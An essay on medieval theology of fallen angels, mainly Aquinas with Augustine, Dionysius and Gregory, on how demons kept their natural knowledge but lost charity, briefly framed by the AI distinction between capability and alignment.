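# Demons who kept their intellect after the fall, and what they show about intelligence without good will

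## What does it mean to say that the demons kept their intellect but lost a good will?

In Christian theology, demons are angels who turned against God. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican friar who wrote the *Summa Theologiae*, taught that after rebelling they kept all the knowledge and power they had by nature but lost God's grace, and with it the love of God that makes a will fully good. On this account, a demon is far more intelligent than any human being and permanently committed to the wrong goal.

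Some people who discuss artificial intelligence have found this teaching interesting because it resembles their distinction between capability and alignment. Capability is what an AI system can do, whatever the purpose. Alignment is the degree to which its goals and conduct match what its makers intend or, in a more demanding sense, what is good. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, draw from it the warning that more intelligence cannot by itself make AI less dangerous. Redding, in *Playing God*, argues that classical Christianity rejects the thesis because, in the Christian view, true intelligence naturally aligns with goodness. That reading seems awkward to reconcile with demons who kept their intellect but lost a good will.

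Others have turned to the angels to ask what a mind is. A philosopher writing in Public Discourse (2024) taught Aquinas's angels alongside classic papers on AI to help the class think about intelligence without assuming that every mind must resemble a human one. The essay concludes that large language models have neither an intellect nor a will. Some readers asked about the demons, and whether there was something demonic in visions of an evil superintelligence, which prompted a sequel, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*. In *La superinteligencia y el Verbo*, Pakaluk (2026) observes that every angel is "superintelligent" compared with the angels below it, and is just as firm that the machine does not think.

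### Minds without bodies

The word "angel" comes from the Greek for "messenger", so it names a job. For Aquinas, the being that does the job is a mind without a body. Freddoso notes in *Angels and Demons* that pagan philosophers had arrived at the idea of such beings without the Bible. An angel has no senses or imagination, and it does not age or die. Freddoso asks the reader to imagine waking up as an angel, with nothing to see or hear, but with an expert's knowledge of mathematics and natural science despite never having taken a course, worked through a long proof or run an experiment.

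Aquinas explains how such a mind works in *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, one of the "questions" that make up the *Summa*. Human beings learn by moving from one known thing to another. A student who understands the axioms of geometry still has years of theorems ahead, whereas an angel who understood them would immediately see everything that follows. Aquinas therefore keeps the word "rational" for human souls and calls angels "intellectual". He considers step-by-step reasoning a sign of a weak intellect, though people tend to regard it as the height of intelligence. Angels understand syllogisms but never need them to find something out.

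This knowledge has limits. An angel can understand at once only what falls under a single concept, and it cannot learn from the natures of things what God may freely decide to do beyond the course of nature. It also does not attend at every moment to everything it naturally knows, and Aquinas's explanation of the fall depends on this last limit.

### The fall in brief

The Bible contains little about how angels became demons. Later medieval writers shared a story that Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, traces to Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, a twelfth-century collection of statements by the Church Fathers that became the compulsory theology textbook. In Lombard's version, God created all the angels good, though unequal, and they all remained good for at least a short time. Then each made a first free choice. Some held to God out of love and, by a further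 grace, became unable to sin. The others sinned by pride and envy and became obstinate, meaning they could never again have a good will. Lucifer, the highest of the angels, sinned first, and the other rebels consented to his sin.

In *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, Aquinas argues that Lucifer wanted to reach his final happiness by his own natural power, when it could only come as a gift. Lucifer did not try to become God's equal, because he knew that was impossible. Pride here means refusing to submit to a superior to whom one owes submission. Envy followed, because someone who wants to be uniquely excellent sees the excellence of others as an obstacle. Aquinas thinks it more probable that Lucifer fell immediately after the first instant of his existence. Lucifer drew the lesser rebels after him by something like exhortation, without forcing them. Aquinas adds that more angels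 stood firm than fell, because sin goes against a creature's natural inclination and what goes against nature happens less often.

Aquinas firmly denies that the demons were evil from the start or by nature. He argues that a mind can grasp goodness in general and that its will naturally tends towards it, so no mind can have a natural bent towards evil.

### Nature, grace and charity

Aquinas explains the gift that Lucifer would not wait for by distinguishing nature from grace. A creature's nature is what belongs to it because of the kind of thing it is, and an angel's natural knowledge is what it knows through that nature alone. Grace is God's free gift, which goes beyond the creature's nature and makes friendship with God possible.

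In *Of The Perfection Of The Angels In The Order Of Grace*, Aquinas distinguishes two kinds of happiness, which correspond to the two terms. The first is the best contemplation a mind can reach by its own strength, and the angels had this from the moment God created them. The second is to see God as he is, which is beyond the natural reach of every created mind. No will can move towards this vision unless God helps it. Aquinas compares the will to fire, which can give off heat and kindle more fire but cannot produce flesh unless something of a higher order uses it as an instrument.

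That help makes charity possible. Charity here means the love of God above all things that comes from grace, and for Aquinas it is the test of a fully good will. Angels also love God naturally, as the source of their existence, but this natural love could not bring them to the higher happiness.

Aquinas thinks the angels probably had grace from the first instant, so the demons can be said to have *lost* charity. He mentions another opinion, that God at first gave the angels only their nature. If that were right, the rebels would never have had charity to lose, though they would still lack it. On Aquinas's own view, grace did not force the angels' choice, because a creature who has grace can fail to use it.

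Aquinas explains that the names of two traditional orders of angels have different sources, "Cherubim" in fullness of knowledge and "Seraphim" in the heat of charity. The first angel to sin is called a Cherub rather than a Seraph because knowledge can coexist with mortal sin (the kind that cuts a creature off from God), while charity cannot. In *The Punishment Of The Demons*, Aquinas makes a similar distinction within the demons' knowledge. What they knew by nature remains intact, but what they knew by grace is reduced or lost.

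### Intellect and will

A mind can keep its knowledge while its love goes wrong only if knowing and loving are different things. Aquinas argues in *The Will Of The Angels* that they belong to two distinct powers, intellect and will, which are identical only in God. A mind takes things into itself through the intellect, so that to know a horse is to have the horse, in a way, within one's understanding, and it goes out towards things through the will. An angel's intellect also knows both good and bad things, whereas its will tends only towards what it takes to be good.

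When an angel loves or grieves, it performs a simple act of will and does not feel an emotion. Fear, anger and desire, as people feel them, need a body, so Aquinas treats the "fury" that older writers attributed to demons as a metaphor.

According to Freddoso's course notes on *Summa Theologiae 1, qq. 50-64*, intellect and will both flow from the angel's essence. A demon therefore still has an intellect and a free will, but it has lost a *good* will, meaning one that aims at its right end. This has little to do with friendliness. Aquinas allows that a demon may sometimes do a good thing, such as telling the truth, in order to deceive.

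Medieval thinkers disagreed fiercely about how closely the will is tied to the intellect. Intellectualism is the view that the will chooses what the intellect judges best, so that a bad choice involves some fault in thinking. Voluntarism is the view that the will can choose against the intellect's best judgment. Hoffmann defines the two more loosely, according to whether a theory explains free action mainly by the intellect or mainly by the will, and concedes that the labels can oversimplify. He counts Aquinas as an intellectualist, which makes the demons a particular problem for Aquinas, because if their thinking was so good, it is hard to see where the fault came in.

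### Evil as a missing good

Aquinas thinks the fall did not wreck the demons' minds, partly because of his general account of evil in *The Distinction between Good and Evil*. He holds that evil is a privation, the absence of a good that a thing ought to have, and not a kind of thing itself. Nobody is evil for lacking the speed of a deer, and a rock is not harmed by being unable to see, but an animal that cannot see is blind, because an animal ought to have sight.

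A privation also needs something to exist in, since there is no blindness without a blind animal. Aquinas infers that evil destroys the good directly opposed to it, as darkness destroys light, but takes nothing from the underlying thing, just as the air in a dark room is still all there. Evil also weakens, but never abolishes, the thing's readiness to receive the lost good. In a demon, then, malice has replaced a right will, but the angelic nature in which the malice exists remains. A wholly evil mind could not exist on this theory, because losing every good would include losing the mind itself.

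The theory of privation does not by itself prove that the demons think as well as they did before the fall. Blindness is also a privation, and it takes away a natural power, so the theory leaves open the possibility that a rebel angel lost its power to understand in the same way. To rule this out, Aquinas needs a further argument about the nature of angels.

### The physician who turns to poisoning

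Aquinas illustrates the difference between skill and will with a grammarian, who can speak ungrammatically on purpose. The mistakes do not show that he has forgotten his grammar, and he may need to know a good deal of it to make them well. Aquinas uses the example to explain why we call people good or bad according to their will. We use everything we have, including our talents, through the will, so a bad will can put even good things to bad use.

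A physician who turns to poisoning is a similar case. Suppose she has treated heart patients for twenty years and then decides to kill one of them for an inheritance. She knows as much medicine as she did when she was saving lives, including which dose steadies the heart and which stops it. Her training even makes her more dangerous than an ordinary poisoner, because she can predict what her colleagues will look for afterwards. Her knowledge is still good in itself, and an honest doctor would be glad to have it. But she no longer directs it towards her patient's health, as she ought to.

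The physician differs from a demon, however, because she has passions, habits and a body. Greed or resentment may cloud her judgment, so that she loses sight of something she would admit on any other day. Aquinas describes an adulterer this way, as someone who still believes that adultery is wrong in general but misjudges the particular act as he chooses it. Years of small dishonesties may also have prepared the physician for the large one. She learned medicine through her senses and can forget it, and illness or age may take away her skill whether or not her will is good. An angel before its first sin had no passions to mislead it and no bad habits, and its knowledge never depended on a brain.

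Unlike the demons' story, the physician's also makes sense without any mention of grace. She may never have had charity in Aquinas's sense, only ordinary decency and a professional conscience, and the reader can still see what she has lost. The demons lost a gift above nature. The example therefore supports the claim that skill can outlast a good will, but it has no bearing on the claim that a fully good will has to come from God.

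Most of the usual explanations of wrongdoing don't apply to a being without passions, habits or a body. Hoffmann argues that this is why the rebel angels were so useful to medieval philosophers. Aristotle, their main authority on human action, had explained wrongdoing by ignorance, passion or a bad upbringing. Passion and upbringing could not explain the angels' first sin, and ignorance hardly could. Medieval philosophers therefore used it to test theories of free will, much as philosophers now use thought experiments.

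A reader can follow the argument and test it without believing that demons exist. Hoffmann separates the question of whether some angels fell, which theologians answered from revelation, from the question of whether such a fall is possible. The second question concerns only whether a set of assumptions about knowledge, will and goodness is consistent. Some of the assumptions are religious, above all that friendship with God is the right end of every mind, but a reader can grant them for the sake of argument and still check what follows. The medieval writers were themselves arguing against Aristotle on this point. He held that bodiless minds are eternal and unchangeable, and they knew he would have thought a fallen one absurd.

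## What did Augustine and the other Church Fathers teach about demonic knowledge?

Aquinas took much of his material on demons from the Church Fathers, the early Christian writers whom medieval theologians treated as authorities. The Fathers had only a few lines of the New Testament to start from, and none of these was written to describe a demon's mind. In Mark 1:24, an unclean spirit shouts at Jesus in a synagogue that it knows he is the Holy One of God. In James 2:19, the writer warns Christians who rely on faith without good works that the demons also believe, and tremble. In 1 Corinthians 8:1, Paul contrasts knowledge, which "puffeth up", with charity, which builds up, but he was addressing Christians who were proud of knowing that idols were nothing and was not discussing the minds of demons.

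Augustine (354–430), the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, brings the first two verses together in one of his *Ten Homilies on the First Epistle of John*. He points out that Peter and the demons made the same confession. Peter told Jesus that he was the Christ, the Son of the living God, and Jesus called him blessed. The demons also called Jesus the Son of God, but nobody praised them. Augustine explains that Peter spoke with love, to embrace Christ, while the demons spoke in the hope that Christ would go away.

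Augustine was warning his congregation not to be satisfied with saying that they believed. His warning required only that the demons' words match Peter's, so the sermon does not show that the demons understood those words as well as Peter did.

### Honouring demons for what they know

The contrast between knowledge and love returns in Augustine's *City of God*, his defence of Christianity against its pagan critics. In Book IX he argues with the Platonists, whom he considered the best of the pagan philosophers. His main opponent is Apuleius, a second-century North African better known today for his novel *The Golden Ass*. Apuleius held that the gods never deal with human beings directly, and that demons, who live in the air between heaven and earth, carry prayers up and bring gifts down. "Demon" therefore did not necessarily mean an evil spirit, and many people thought that at least some demons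 were good and deserved worship.

Apuleius defined demons as living beings with rational minds, souls subject to passion, bodies of air and endless lives. Augustine found nothing in this list that good people have and bad people lack. Apuleius had written that emotions toss the demons' minds about like a stormy sea. Augustine replied that the mind ought to govern the passions. If the passions govern it instead, a demon with a more forceful mind will only be more intent on deceiving people.

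Augustine also argues that good demons could not mediate between gods and human beings, as the Platonists believed they did. In this scheme, the gods are immortal and happy, while human beings are mortal and miserable. A go-between must share one quality with each side, so it has to be either mortal and happy or immortal and miserable. A good demon that lived forever would be happy, and would then belong with the gods. The demons must therefore be immortal and miserable. Augustine identifies Christ as the mortal and happy go-between, since Christ was mortal for a time and never stopped being blessed. The argument works only if every rational being is either blessed or miserable, and a Platonist who believed in degrees of happiness could reject that.

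Some defenders of demon worship said that demons were only what other people called angels. Augustine answers that Scripture never uses the word "demon" for a good spirit, and that even a pagan would not compliment his slave by telling him "You have a demon". He reports that the word derives from a Greek word for knowledge. An editor's note traces this etymology to Plato's *Cratylus*, where it is a compliment. Augustine turns it into a criticism by citing Paul. He says that knowledge does no good without charity, and that the demons "have knowledge without charity", which is why they are so swollen with pride that they crave divine honours.

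Whether or not the etymology is right, Augustine's argument rests on his next claim, that the demons *know* these honours belong to the true God and still demand them from anyone they can influence. He adds that the people who failed to recognise Christ shared the demons' pride but not their knowledge, so pride can go with a great deal of knowledge or with very little.

The formula was therefore aimed at people who honoured demons because demons seemed to know so much. Augustine could not easily reply that demons knew nothing, since the Gospels show them recognising Christ when most human beings did not. He accepted that they knew a great deal but denied that this made them worth worshipping.

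In the following chapter Augustine returns to the demons who asked Jesus whether he had come to destroy them before the time. He concludes that they feared Christ's power to punish and did not love his righteousness. To feel this fear, a demon has to believe that there is a judge who can punish it and will. On Augustine's view these beliefs are true, but the demon does not love the justice that the judge upholds, and learning more about the judge would not make it do so.

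Even so, Augustine thinks the demons knew Christ less fully than the good angels, who knew him as the eternal Word of God and rejoiced in him. The demons knew him only through some effects of his power, which their senses could detect more easily than human senses could, and they learned only as much as he chose to show them. When he let these signs fade, the devil began to doubt whether he was the Christ and tempted him in order to find out. So the demons' knowledge is narrower than the angels' as well as loveless, and Augustine soon adds that demons are often mistaken about the future.

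### How demons predict

Augustine had already explained demonic foresight in *On the Divination of Demons*, a short work that scholars usually date to between about 406 and 410. Mattias Gassman translated it in 2020. The work grew out of a Holy Week conversation in which some Christian laymen asked how a pagan oracle had predicted the fall of the Serapeum, the temple of Serapis in Alexandria, which was destroyed in 391 or 392. Speaking for their pagan acquaintances, they first suggested that God must approve of divination, because an all-powerful and just God allows it. Augustine answered that God also allows murder and theft. They then suggested that divination might be good because only God's power could explain something so impressive.

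In reply, Augustine makes divination look ordinary. Demons, he says, have bodies of air, which give them sharper senses than ours and let them move faster than any bird. They also live far longer than people do and so have much more experience. With these advantages they can predict a good deal without any help from God:

- Some predictions are really news. A demon perceives an event and reports it to people who would otherwise have to wait for a messenger.
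- Some are announcements of the demon's own plans. If God allows it to spoil the air and spread sickness, it can foretell the sickness.
- Some come from natural signs. A demon foresees a storm from the state of the air, much as a doctor foresees the course of an illness.
- Some come from reading people. Strong emotion shows on anyone's face, and Augustine supposes that calmer thoughts leave fainter traces in the body, which a demon's senses can detect.

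None of this makes a demon better than a good human being. A hound has a keener nose than its master, and an eagle can spot a fish from a great height, but nobody thinks either animal is superior to a human. Augustine says the same about experience. Decent young men do not look up to wicked old men for having seen more of life, or to a doctor, sailor or farmer with a corrupt will, even if his forecasts seem like magic to people who don't know the trade. Aquinas made much the same point with his example of the grammarian more than eight centuries later.

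The treatise also explains why the demons' predictions fail. God may overrule what the demons had planned, or the good angels may alter the natural causes on which the demons based their predictions. Augustine compares this to a doctor who correctly reads every sign of recovery in a patient, who then dies of an external cause the doctor did not know about. Demons also lie, because they enjoy misleading people, and when a prediction proves false they arrange for their human interpreters to take the blame.

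Augustine thinks the demon whose oracle started the conversation had little to be proud of. The Hebrew prophets had long ago foretold the end of the pagan gods, and the demons knew these prophecies. Augustine suggests they may have kept quiet for so long because they didn't believe it would happen to them, because they doubted it, or because they were certain of it and afraid of losing their worshippers. He doesn't choose between these explanations. Their silence was a clever deception if they were certain, but if they read the prophecies and could not believe them, they misjudged the prediction that concerned them most.

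*Demonic Phenomena*, a modern study of the wonders Augustine attributes to demons, describes what he thought they could and could not do. Demons have power over bodies and appearances, but not over human understanding or will. They know bodily things only from the outside, somewhat as a scientist does, whereas the angels contemplate them in God. Demons learned much of what they know after their fall and go on learning from experience, so a demon in Augustine's own day would have known more about human affairs than it did when it fell.

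### The sentence that Aquinas cut short

Aquinas relied on an unknown author for the claim that the demons' gifts survived the fall intact. This author wrote in Greek in the late fifth or early sixth century, under the name of Dionysius the Areopagite, an Athenian whom Saint Paul had converted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudo-Dionysius the Areopagite* explains that this identity gave his works almost apostolic authority in the Middle Ages. Scholars did not seriously challenge the identity until the fifteenth century. Rohstock notes in *How Evil Happens to Be* that his thinking about evil owed a great deal to Proclus, a pagan Platonist of the fifth century.

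In the fourth chapter of *The Divine Names*, Dionysius tries to explain how demons can exist if everything comes from the Good and longs for it. He denies that they are evil by nature, because they come from God, who produces only good things. They also could not have fallen from goodness if they had always been evil. If they were evil to themselves by nature, they would destroy themselves, but they still exist. Finally, he argues that evil is unstable, so anything that always stays the same must be good in that respect. This last argument is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's view that the will of the demons has become fixed in evil.

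Dionysius treats the evil in demons as a privation, as Aquinas later did. They still exist, live and think, but they have stopped doing the good that is proper to an angel. Even the irrational anger and desire that people attribute to demons are not evil in every creature, since a lion without its fierceness would no longer be a lion.

Dionysius writes that the angelic gifts the demons received have not changed and are still complete and "all luminous". He adds that the demons do not see, because they have blunted their powers of seeing the good.

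In the *Summa* article *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened*, Aquinas quotes only the first part of this sentence. He reasons that knowledge of truth is one of the gifts in question, so the demons must still have some. A little later, he reports Dionysius as saying that the *natural* gifts remain entire *in them*. Dionysius had called the gifts "angelic", and just beforehand he had said that the demons fell away from the whole good that God gave them. Aquinas puts more emphasis on the unchanged gifts than on how well the demons can still use them.

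The shortened quotation matters because Aquinas built so much on this chapter. *Motifs PS.-Dionysiens dans la démonologie de Thomas d'Aquin*, a study of his sources, examines how he developed his view of the fallen angels' goodness and intact nature from it. According to the full sentence, the demons have all the gifts of an angel but have made themselves unable to see properly what is good. A reader given only the first half might think that their minds work perfectly and serve a bad will.

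How serious the fault is depends on what Dionysius means by the power of seeing the good. If it is part of an angel's natural intellect, then the demons have damaged their intellect, and Aquinas cannot use the sentence to show that it is intact. But Dionysius may mean that the demons are more like a woman with healthy eyes who sees nothing because she keeps them shut. That would fit his insistence that the gifts have not changed, although "blunted" suggests real damage.

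Aquinas could also accept Dionysius's whole sentence by treating the sight of the good as a gift of grace, since he agrees that the demons have entirely lost the knowledge that produces love. He therefore had no need to hide the second half, and he argued separately, from the nature of angels, that the demons' natural knowledge is undiminished. But Dionysius's sentence does not itself distinguish natural knowledge from knowledge by grace, so anyone who cites it as evidence of an undamaged intellect has to add that distinction.

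The rest of the chapter gives further reason to think the fault lies partly in the intellect. Rohstock quotes a later passage in which Dionysius lists a lack of knowledge among the failings that make up evil, along with weakness and a lack of desire for the Good. Dionysius also holds that nobody aims at evil, and that whoever does wrong is pursuing something that seems good. Every wrong choice, including a demon's, therefore apparently involves some failure to see what is good.

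### Satan among the angels

Gregory the Great, pope from 590 to 604, approached the question through the Book of Job, where Satan appears before God among "the sons of God". In the second book of his commentary, *Moralia on Job*, Gregory takes these sons to be the good angels and asks how Satan could be among them. He answers that Satan had lost his blessedness but not the nature that made him like them.

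The Gospel promises the sight of God only to the pure in heart, which raised the further puzzle of how Satan could come before God. Gregory answers that Satan came before God to be seen, but did not see God. He compares Satan to a blind man standing in the sun, who is lit by it but cannot see its light. Dionysius says something similar about the demons and their luminous gifts, but in Gregory's comparison the light is God's own.

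Gregory says less about how well Satan can think. He says the good angels know so much more than people do because they contemplate God, the source of all knowledge. Satan no longer contemplates God, so on this account he must have lost an enormous amount of knowledge, but Gregory does not say how much he still has. The passage is good evidence that Gregory thought a fallen angel kept its nature, but not that he thought its mind was as good as ever.

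Augustine also believed that the devil's nature was good. In a later book of *City of God*, he writes that God took away some of what he had given the devil and left the rest, so that the devil could feel the loss. Augustine takes this pain as a sign that some good remains, because a being with nothing good left could not grieve over what it had lost. He even treats the devil's wicked will as proof of a good nature, since turning away from God is a fault only in a creature that was made to stay with him. He says the fallen angels still have the life of reason and could not lose it even if they wanted to, but it is "darkened with folly".

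All three writers therefore held that God made the demons good, that they became evil by turning away from him, and that they kept their nature. They described the damage differently, as folly, blunted sight or blindness to God, but none of these descriptions suggests a mind that works just as it did before. The Fathers disagreed more openly about whether a demon could ever repent, which Origen seemed to allow and John of Damascus denied.

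Augustine and Dionysius also disagreed about whether demons have bodies. Augustine thought demons perceive the world through bodies of air, and he explained much of their knowledge by the quality of those bodies. Dionysius thought demons have no bodies, and he argued that the body can't be what makes a soul evil, since demons are evil without one. Aquinas agreed that demons are bodiless, so he could not explain their knowledge by keen senses, but he could still use Augustine's point that they learn from long experience.

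## What exactly did the demons keep and lose, according to Aquinas?

Aquinas answers this in the first article of question 64 in the *Summa*'s first part, *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened*. The article specifically asks whether the demons have lost the knowledge of *all* truth. Aquinas divides an angel's knowledge into three kinds and argues that the fall affected each differently.

Natural knowledge comes with the angel's nature. Grace can add speculative knowledge of divine secrets that God chooses to share. A mind can know these secrets without loving God any more for it. Grace can also give the gift of wisdom, a knowledge of God that produces love.

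| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The angel itself, other angels, the physical world, and God as far as a created mind can know him unaided | Undiminished |
| Speculative, from grace | Divine secrets, such as God's becoming human in Christ | Smaller, but not gone |
| Wisdom, from grace | God, in a way that produces love | Gone entirely, along with charity |

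The natural knowledge that demons kept includes some knowledge of God. Aquinas considers an objection based on the Gospel promise that the pure in heart will see God. Demons are impure, so it seems they cannot know God, and if they cannot know the most knowable thing of all, they presumably know nothing else either. Aquinas replies that demons lack the purity that comes with grace but still have a purity of nature, which is enough for the knowledge of God that belongs to an angel by nature. That knowledge is higher than any a human being could reach unaided, but far short of seeing God as he is.

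Aquinas says the demons never had the direct vision of God that the good angels now have, so they did not lose it. Because they lack it, they know fewer of God's secrets than the good angels do. All the angels knew something from the beginning about the kingdom of God that Christ would complete, but those who came to see God learned far more. The demons, as Augustine had said, learned only as much as God chose to show them. Aquinas thinks they would never have brought about the crucifixion if they had known fully and certainly who Christ was.

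Another objection is that the demons would be happy if they knew so much. Some philosophers had taught that the greatest human happiness lies in knowing bodiless minds. A demon knows such a mind by knowing itself, so on this theory it would have that happiness even while being punished. Aquinas answers that happiness comes from reaching something higher than oneself. Angels are above us, so knowing them would give us happiness of a kind. But angels know one another as naturally as we know the things we see and touch, so a demon can keep all its natural knowledge and still be miserable.

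### The argument from simplicity

Aquinas has quoted Dionysius on the angelic gifts that have not changed, but he also offers an argument of his own. A judge can punish a man by having someone cut off his hand or foot. Aquinas thinks nothing comparable can happen to an angel. With the unstated steps filled in, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. An angel is by nature an intellect.
2. Its substance is simple, which means that it has no parts.
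3. To take something away from a nature is to remove a part of it.
4. So no punishment can take away any of an angel's natural powers.
5. An angel's natural knowledge follows from its nature.
6. So the demons' natural knowledge is as great as it ever was.

The third step is doubtful, because a thing can weaken without losing a part, as tea can cool without any of it leaving the cup. If an angel's intellect could weaken in the same way, its simplicity would not prevent this, only the loss of a part, and Aquinas could conclude only that the demons still have minds.

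Reading the Summa, a blog that works through the text question by question, suggests a better interpretation of the argument, in which removing anything from an angel's nature would turn the angel into something else. Weakening its mind would do the same if its strength of mind is part of what makes it the angel it is. Aquinas has grounds for thinking so, since he holds that each angel is the only member of its species and that some angels are by nature more intelligent than others. The twentieth-century Thomist Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange explains in *Angelic Nature And Knowledge* that a higher angel has a stronger intellect and needs fewer ideas, much as a wise person can grasp a whole science through a few principles. On this view, if Lucifer's mind sank to the level of a lesser angel's, Lucifer would no longer exist, and some other angel would have taken his place.

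Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark that the forms of things are like numbers. If you take one from six, you get a different number, not a weaker six. Likewise, taking something from an angel's nature would leave a different nature, not a weaker version of the same one. This version of the argument is stronger, but it no longer rests mainly on the simplicity of an angel's nature. A reader also has to accept that natures come in exact grades, like whole numbers, and that no angel can fall below its own grade.

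Even then, the argument shows more clearly that the angel keeps its *power* to know than that it keeps what it knows. Angels understand the world through ideas that God gave them. Aquinas calls these ideas "connatural" and says that angels received them together with their intellectual nature, in a passage quoted in *Of God and His Creatures*, an annotated English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*. But an angel has many ideas even though it has no parts, and it isn't obvious why God could not remove one of them and leave the angel's substance unchanged. Aquinas would probably reply that ideas so closely bound up with a nature cannot be separated from it. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the angel's having no parts alone.

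### What sin does to human nature

Aquinas believed that sin weakens human beings. In *Of The Effects Of Sin*, from the second part of the *Summa*, he asks whether sin diminishes "the good of nature". An objector argues that human sin is no worse than the devil's, and the devil's natural good survived intact, so ours should too.

Aquinas replies that the good of human nature can mean three things. It can mean what makes us human, including the powers of the soul, and sin does not reduce this at all. It can mean our natural inclination to virtue, which every sin reduces. Or it can mean original justice, the gift by which God kept the first human beings in good order, and this disappeared completely with Adam's sin. Aquinas says that when Dionysius wrote that the demons' gifts remain entire, he meant only existence, life and understanding.

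Aquinas thinks that sin leaves the powers of the human soul intact, even though human beings are not simple, so his view that sin spares a creature's basic powers does not depend on the argument from simplicity. Simplicity does protect angels from another kind of harm, one that has little to do with sin as such. Angels have no organs to injure, so they cannot lose an eye or suffer a blow to the head as human beings can.

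The reply also limits what "entire" means. If Dionysius meant only existence, life and understanding, his sentence does not show that the demons' inclination to virtue is as strong as it was before the fall. A demon could have kept every natural gift on Dionysius's list and still have suffered the kind of loss that Aquinas sees in human sinners.

To explain that loss, Aquinas has to say how an inclination can keep shrinking without ever disappearing. He rejects some theologians' comparison with repeatedly cutting off half of what remains of a metre of string, which leaves 50 centimetres, then 25, then 12.5, but never zero. Each cut removes less than the one before, so the comparison would require every sin to do less harm than the last, and Aquinas argues that a later sin may well be worse.

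Aquinas prefers to think of sin as an obstacle. Clouds can keep light from reaching a transparent body, but however many gather, the body remains just as transparent. In the same way, each sin puts an obstacle between the sinner and virtue without changing the rational nature in which the inclination to virtue is rooted. He says that even souls in hell keep this root, since otherwise they would feel no remorse.

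An obstacle of this kind can hinder a thing that has no parts, so the simplicity of a demon's mind does not rule out its being hindered, even if nothing can be removed from it. Aquinas allows that sin hinders human thinking in this way. He lists ignorance among the four "wounds" of human nature, with malice, weakness and disordered desire, and says that sin obscures our reason "especially in practical matters".

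Part of his explanation cannot apply to angels. Original justice gave human reason control over the lower parts of the soul, and demons have no bodily appetites to control. But original justice also kept reason itself subject to God, and the demons have given up that subjection. The argument from simplicity gives Aquinas good grounds for saying that a demon's intellect is as powerful as it was before the fall, but it does not show that the demon always uses this power well, least of all when deciding what to do.

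### Knowledge by night

Aquinas calls the demons' knowledge "nocturnal". He adapts the term from Augustine, who read the mornings and evenings of the creation story as two ways angels know things. In morning knowledge, an angel knows creatures in the divine Word, through whom God made them. In evening knowledge, it knows them in their own natures and refers them to the praise of their Creator. An objector points out that demons have neither kind of knowledge, and concludes that they know nothing.

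Aquinas accepts that the demons do neither. He says creatures are dark compared with God, so knowledge of them in their own natures is like evening, when some light remains. Good angels keep this light by referring what they know to God. When an angel stops doing so, its knowledge becomes like night, with no light left.

Aquinas has just said that the demons' natural knowledge is undiminished, so they are not ignorant, even though the name suggests it. A good angel and a demon of equal natural intelligence could know the same things about how a lion hunts, but only the good angel would also see the lion as a reason to praise its maker. Aquinas says in the same article that the demons lost the light of grace but kept the light of their intellectual nature.

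Aquinas had not always explained the image this way. In *De veritate*, an earlier collection of his disputed questions, he says that "morning" and "evening" stand for a beginning and an end and have nothing to do with shadows. He then offers an alternative, that every created intellect is shadowy compared with God's and bright only so far as it imitates him. "Nocturnal" knowledge makes sense only on the second explanation, because a day divided into a beginning and an end doesn't need a third part.

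### Three ways of learning

The demons also go on learning. People know some truths naturally, learn others from a teacher and discover others by long experience. The last objection in the article is that demons can do none of these, because their natures are dark, good angels would have no fellowship with them, and experience requires senses. Aquinas replies that demons learn in all three ways.

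Demons know some things by the subtlety of their nature, the fineness and quickness of an angelic mind. They know others because the good angels reveal them. A demon's will is opposed to a good angel's, but their minds are still alike enough for the demon to understand what the angel reveals. In *The Ordering Of The Bad Angels*, a later question of the *Summa*, Aquinas explains why a good angel would do this. God sometimes uses demons to punish the wicked or test the good, so they need to know what he has decided, much as an executioner has to hear the sentence from the judge's officials. Aquinas may have been thinking of Satan's part in the story of Job.

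Finally, demons learn from long experience, although they have no senses. Aquinas says that their innate ideas come to match particular things as those things begin to exist. A demon has always known what a storm is, for example, but may not have known that one would strike this coast tonight. When the storm comes, it matches the idea the demon already had, and the demon knows that the storm is present.

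*Of God and His Creatures* raises the difficulty that if angels get their likenesses of things from God, who made those things, it seems they should know all future events. Aquinas denies that they do, and his account of experience tries to explain how a mind can already have the idea of something but not know that it will happen until it does. The editor adds that John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian of the generation after Aquinas, did not accept the view that angels get no ideas from things. The editor considers the question very much open.

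Aquinas inherited these three ways of learning from Isidore of Seville, the Spanish bishop and encyclopaedist who died in 636. Isidore wrote in his *Sentences* that demons have keen foreknowledge through the subtlety of their nature, their experience of the ages and revelation from higher powers. His modern editor had tentatively traced this passage to Augustine's *On the Divination of Demons*. Elfassi (2017), in *New Sources of Isidorian Angelology (Sententiae I.10)*, instead traces it to Augustine's *Literal Commentary on Genesis*, which shares several of Isidore's words. He also finds no other sign that Isidore or his contemporaries in Spain knew the treatise on divination.

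In the Genesis commentary, Augustine argued that astrologers are sometimes right because evil spirits tell them the truth in order to deceive people. As in the treatise on divination, he credited these spirits with finer bodies and keener senses. Isidore's summary omits the bodies and senses and mentions only "subtlety of nature". Isidore probably didn't mean to deny that demons have bodies, since he gives them bodies of air in his encyclopaedia, the *Etymologies*. But the shorter wording suited Aquinas, who thought demons had no bodies.

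The list reached the medieval schools through Peter Lombard's *Sentences*. Rhona Beare's translation of the relevant part (book II, distinction 7) appears in *A Most Mysterious ‘Angelic’ Manuscript* (Di Gravio, 2001), with notes that identify Lombard's immediate source as the *Summa Sententiarum*, a slightly older handbook. Somewhere along the way, Isidore's "foreknowledge" had become "knowledge", which turned a list of reasons why demons are good at predicting things into a general account of how they know anything.

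Lombard says only that the demons, though malice has hardened them, have not *utterly* lost their keen senses, which would be true even of a demon that had lost half of what it knew. Aquinas goes well beyond Lombard's standard textbook in saying that their natural knowledge has not diminished at all, which helps to explain why he needed the argument from simplicity.

### Ranks among the demons

Freddoso points out that the *Summa* discusses angels in two places, first among the things God created and later in its account of how God governs the world. The later discussion covers what the demons can do to one another and to us.

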